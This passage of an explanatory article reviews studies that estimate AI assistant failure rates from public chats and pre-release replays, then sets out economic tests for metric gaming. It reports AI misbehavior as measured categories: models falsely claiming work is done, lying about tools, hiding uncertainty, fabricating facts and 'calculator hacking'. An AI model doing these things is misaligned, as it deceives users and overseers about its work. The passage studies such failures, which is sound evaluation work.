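Estimates were far worse for failures linked to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. Six of the 19 kinds of failure were linked to these tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The errors for those six were about 37 times larger than for the other 13. The live figures came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent tasks than Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the study doesn't show how inaccurate estimates from WildChat would be for Codex. WildChat's conversations are a poor match for agent tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more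 than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The gas supplier could learn something from public chats about an assistant that answers questions, but very little about one that issues refunds.

Outside researchers also lack access to a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader could read. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misbehavior categories only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because an answer that sounds confident may not show that the model had doubts.

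### One company's grader and rules

For the main study, OpenAI defined the failures, supplied the live figures and built the grader, which scored both the WildChat answers and the live ones. If the grader missed half of all harmful answers about self-harm in both sets, the two rates could still match, but both would be half the true figure. The study shows that public conversations can roughly reproduce OpenAI's count of failures, but not that the count is right. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, which is some reassurance. A stronger check would be for outsiders to grade a sample of the same answers under their own definitions.

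Sheahan and Carroll do raise this concern about a smaller experiment, in which GPT-5.4 judged 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They accept that GPT-5.4 may have favored OpenAI's models. When o3 judged the same answers, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

The ranking also closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models both covered. Everyday failures may predict dangerous ones, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures such as making things up. They don't know which explanation is right, so a company shouldn't treat a good WildChat score as evidence that its model would behave well when the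 stakes are high.

### Forecasting failures before release

Williams and colleagues got better estimates by replaying OpenAI's own recent conversations, with an average error of 1.75-fold for three GPT-5 models, compared with 2.44-fold for WildChat. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was 1.5-fold but the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger.

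The most careful test was of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers forecast how often each of 20 kinds of failure would occur, then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 live conversations. Some of the results are below, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
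| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as forecast. The forecast for emotional reliance would have been falsely reassuring, because it predicted a small improvement but the live rate rose about two and a half times.

Replaying conversations was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the live rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models handled badly. For extremist content, the usual tests recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model, so they did not predict that the live rate would rise more than fivefold with GPT-5.4.

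The replays did less well when compared with simply assuming that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. A company wants forecasts mainly for those categories, but it can't know in advance which ones they will be.

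OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly in advance. According to the full paper, Williams and colleagues filed forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved their method and replaced the forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the live results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse by comparison. Disclosing this makes the findings more believable, but the final forecasts weren't a strict test of predicting failures before release.

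To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference in failure rates had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors, including the missed calculator hacking. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Any company can run this check with its current assistant before trusting a forecast for the next one.

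Agent tasks are harder to replay because files and websites change, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Few companies keep such complete records, so this result may not hold for a gas supplier's refund system.

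Replays can't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including one.

### Does the metric still agree with the outcome?

Once a company has an independent measure of outcomes, it can test whether rewards have damaged its metric. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, compare the metric's correlation with the true goal before and after people have a reason to raise it:

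ρ = Cov(*m*, *V*) ÷ (σ*ₘ* × σ*ᵥ*)

Here *m* is the metric and *V* is the true goal. The covariance, Cov, is positive if *m* and *V* tend to be high together. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, σ*ₘ* and σ*ᵥ*, gives the correlation, ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1. A fall in ρ after the company starts rewarding high scores indicates distortion, because high scores can then come from effort to raise the number as well as from good work.

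Courty and Marschke applied the test to a change in the US job-training program, which began to reward centers for how trainees were doing three months after leaving. In a later summary, they say they found "some evidence" that the correlation fell. Sloof and van Praag (2014) call the support weak in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*.

A 2004 draft by Courty and Marschke treats a falling correlation between a metric and its goal as a sign of gaming, while the published version calls it distortion. The difference matters because people may respond to a reward by doing useful work in the wrong proportions rather than by wasting effort on the metric. Sloof and van Praag explain that the covariance can distinguish the two. If it also falls, and the overall reward for good work has not weakened, some effort is going into activities that raise the metric without helping the goal.

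Sloof and van Praag used both tests on American companies that switched, mostly in the 1990s, to paying their executives according to "economic value added", which is roughly a company's profit minus the cost of the capital it uses. In 34 of these companies, the average correlation between changes in this measure and returns to shareholders fell from 0.30 in the eight years before the switch to 0.07 in the eight years after. In similar companies that did not switch, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.10.

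Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Companies were more likely to adopt the measure if it had tracked their share returns unusually well, and an unusually high correlation tends to drop back by itself. Sloof and van Praag therefore also compared the adopters with companies that had started from the same correlation. The extra fall among the adopters shrank from 0.32 to 0.16. With ten years of data on each side, it was 0.09, which could be due to chance.

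Their evidence of gaming is weaker than their evidence of distortion. The covariance fell only slightly among the adopters, and most of the gap between the two groups came from a rise among the other companies.

An AI company can easily create the same illusion by trying ten metrics in a pilot and keeping the one that best matches a user survey. A comparison group that isn't rewarded for the metric helps show how much of any later fall in that match is due to the reward.

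Suppose an outside firm phones 1,000 of the gas supplier's customers and asks whether their problem is solved. It does this once before the team is offered a bonus for its resolution rate and once after. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Before the bonus | After, if the team games the metric | After, if the service improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved, and solved | 540 | 560 | 850 |
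| Counted as resolved, but not solved | 120 | 240 | 50 |
| Not counted as resolved, but solved | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Not counted as resolved, and not solved | 280 | 160 | 50 |
| Reported resolution rate | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Problems really solved | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of "resolved" problems really solved | 82% | 70% | 94% |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

For yes-or-no data, the covariance is the share of customers who are "yes" on both, minus the product of the separate shares. Before the bonus, it is 0.54 − 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.144. The standard deviations are √(0.66 × 0.34) = 0.474 and √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.490, so the correlation is 0.144 ÷ (0.474 × 0.490) = 0.62.

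If the team games the metric, the reported rate rises by 14 points, no additional customers get help, and the correlation drops to 0.41. But the correlation also drops, to 0.44, if the service really improves, because almost everyone's problem is solved and few differences between customers are left for the metric to track. The covariance also falls, to 0.04. A company that relied on the correlation alone might scrap a metric that was working. It should first check how many problems were really solved, and what share of the problems marked "resolved" really were.

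### Results crowded at a cut-off

If its target has a cut-off, a company can also look for gaming without outcome data by checking whether results cluster on the passing side, as English ambulance times did at eight minutes. Courty and Marschke cite a similar finding by Oettinger that undergraduates' marks clustered slightly above grade boundaries.

Suppose a chat service tells its reviewers to decide on every flagged conversation within 24 hours.

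| Time from flag to decision | Decisions before the target | Decisions after the target |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 hours | 700 | 560 |
| 20 to 22 hours | 50 | 50 |
| 22 to 24 hours | 50 | 240 |
| 24 to 26 hours | 50 | 10 |
| Over 26 hours | 150 | 140 |

After the target is introduced, 240 decisions fall in the last two hours before the deadline and 10 in the two hours after it, a gap of 230. If each decision were equally likely to fall on either side, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 32 (2 × √250).

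The pile-up alone doesn't show whether users are better off. English emergency departments had a large spike at four hours, and there is good evidence that the deadline saved lives. The company needs to know where the extra decisions in the pile-up came from. Here, the number of late decisions fell by 50, so some people got a faster response. But the number made in under 20 hours fell by 140, so more people probably waited longer than got a faster response. The share of decisions made on time still rose from 80% to 85%.

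A pile-up can also have an innocent cause, such as a shift that always ends at the same hour. The company can check for this by looking at the same reviewers' times on a queue with no deadline.

A single assistant with one resolution rate a month has too few results to form a pile-up, but the timing of its managers' actions may still show signs of gaming. According to Courty and Marschke, Oyer compared similar companies whose fiscal years ended on different dates and found that sales varied more at the end of the fiscal year, when firms calculated salespeople's bonuses. The gas supplier could check whether changes to its assistant's menus or definitions cluster in the last week of each quarter. Courty and Marschke also cite a study by Jacob and Levitt, who looked for cheating teachers by combining unexpected jumps in test scores with suspicious patterns of answers. Combining two signs reduces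 the risk of accusing someone whose results really improved.

### A proposal for changing a metric

The procedure below is a proposal, and all its figures are invented. It combines checks that have been useful separately in other settings, but that doesn't prove the combination would work for an assistant.

The gas and electricity supplier wants to replace its deflection rate with a "settled rate". This is the share of all conversations in which the customer got an answer or reached a person, and did not contact the supplier again by chat or phone about the same problem within 14 days.

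The supplier first writes down exactly which customers count as settled and which count as having returned. For example, a customer who gives up in the queue is not settled, and one who calls about a different bill has not returned. If the supplier later changes a definition, it publishes the rate under both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters.

For the first six months, the supplier records both the old and new metrics and attaches no reward to either. Its gas and electricity teams get a fixed payment equal to their average bonus from the year before. An analyst outside both teams records the deflection rate, so that the teams don't keep using it to guide their work. The supplier records the old and new metrics over the same weeks because failure rates can drift. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure varied more during one model's time in use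 than between that model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

Meanwhile, an outside firm measures what happened to customers. Each quarter it picks customers of each team at random from the full log, including those who gave up, and phones them three weeks after their conversation to ask whether the problem is solved. It keeps calling until 1,000 customers per team have answered. Outside reviewers also read every conversation that mentions a smell of gas, medical equipment or disconnection, plus a random 500 of the rest, and record whether each urgent customer reached staff.

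From the third quarter, a coin toss decides which team gets a bonus for its settled rate. The other keeps its fixed payment and serves as a comparison. The supplier has already published the rules for ending the bonus:

- It suspends the bonus if the share of settled customers who say their problem is solved falls more than five points below its starting level, unless the other team's share falls just as far.
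- It suspends the bonus if fewer than 60% of urgent customers reach staff in any quarter, down from 67% at the start.
- It retires the metric as a target if either happens twice, or if reviewers find that the team could raise the rate again in the same way.

The gas team wins the coin toss, and these are its results.

| Quarter | Bonus depends on | Deflection rate | Settled rate | All customers who say the problem is solved | Settled customers who say so |
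|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 85% | 62% | 60% | 82% |
| 2 | Nothing | 84% | 63% | 61% | 82% |
| 3 | Settled rate | 80% | 70% | 64% | 81% |
| 4 | Settled rate | 79% | 77% | 64% | 73% |

The third quarter looks like a success because the settled rate rises and more customers say they got help. In the fourth quarter the settled rate rises another seven points, but the share of customers with solved problems stays the same. Among settled customers, that share is now nine points below its starting level, while the electricity team's figure is still 82%. With more than 600 settled customers in each sample, chance would rarely produce a fall of more than about five points, so the supplier suspends the bonus.

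Reviewers then read the conversations of settled customers whose problems were not solved. They find that the assistant has started telling people with billing errors to allow 15 working days for a correction. Most of these customers wait, and complain only after the 14 days are over. The team may have had an honest reason for the new wording, but the team could raise the rate the same way again, so the supplier retires the metric as a target. The supplier could extend the window to 30 days, but that would be a new metric and would have to go through another six months without a reward.

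The procedure can miss the customers who suffered most, because they may be the least likely to answer the phone. Comparing two teams also works poorly if they handle different problems. The procedure is expensive for a small company, and one that reached only 250 customers a quarter would reliably detect only falls of about nine points or more. Even a small company can write its rules for retiring the new metric before the first results arrive, when no manager has yet earned a bonus from the metric or praised it in public.
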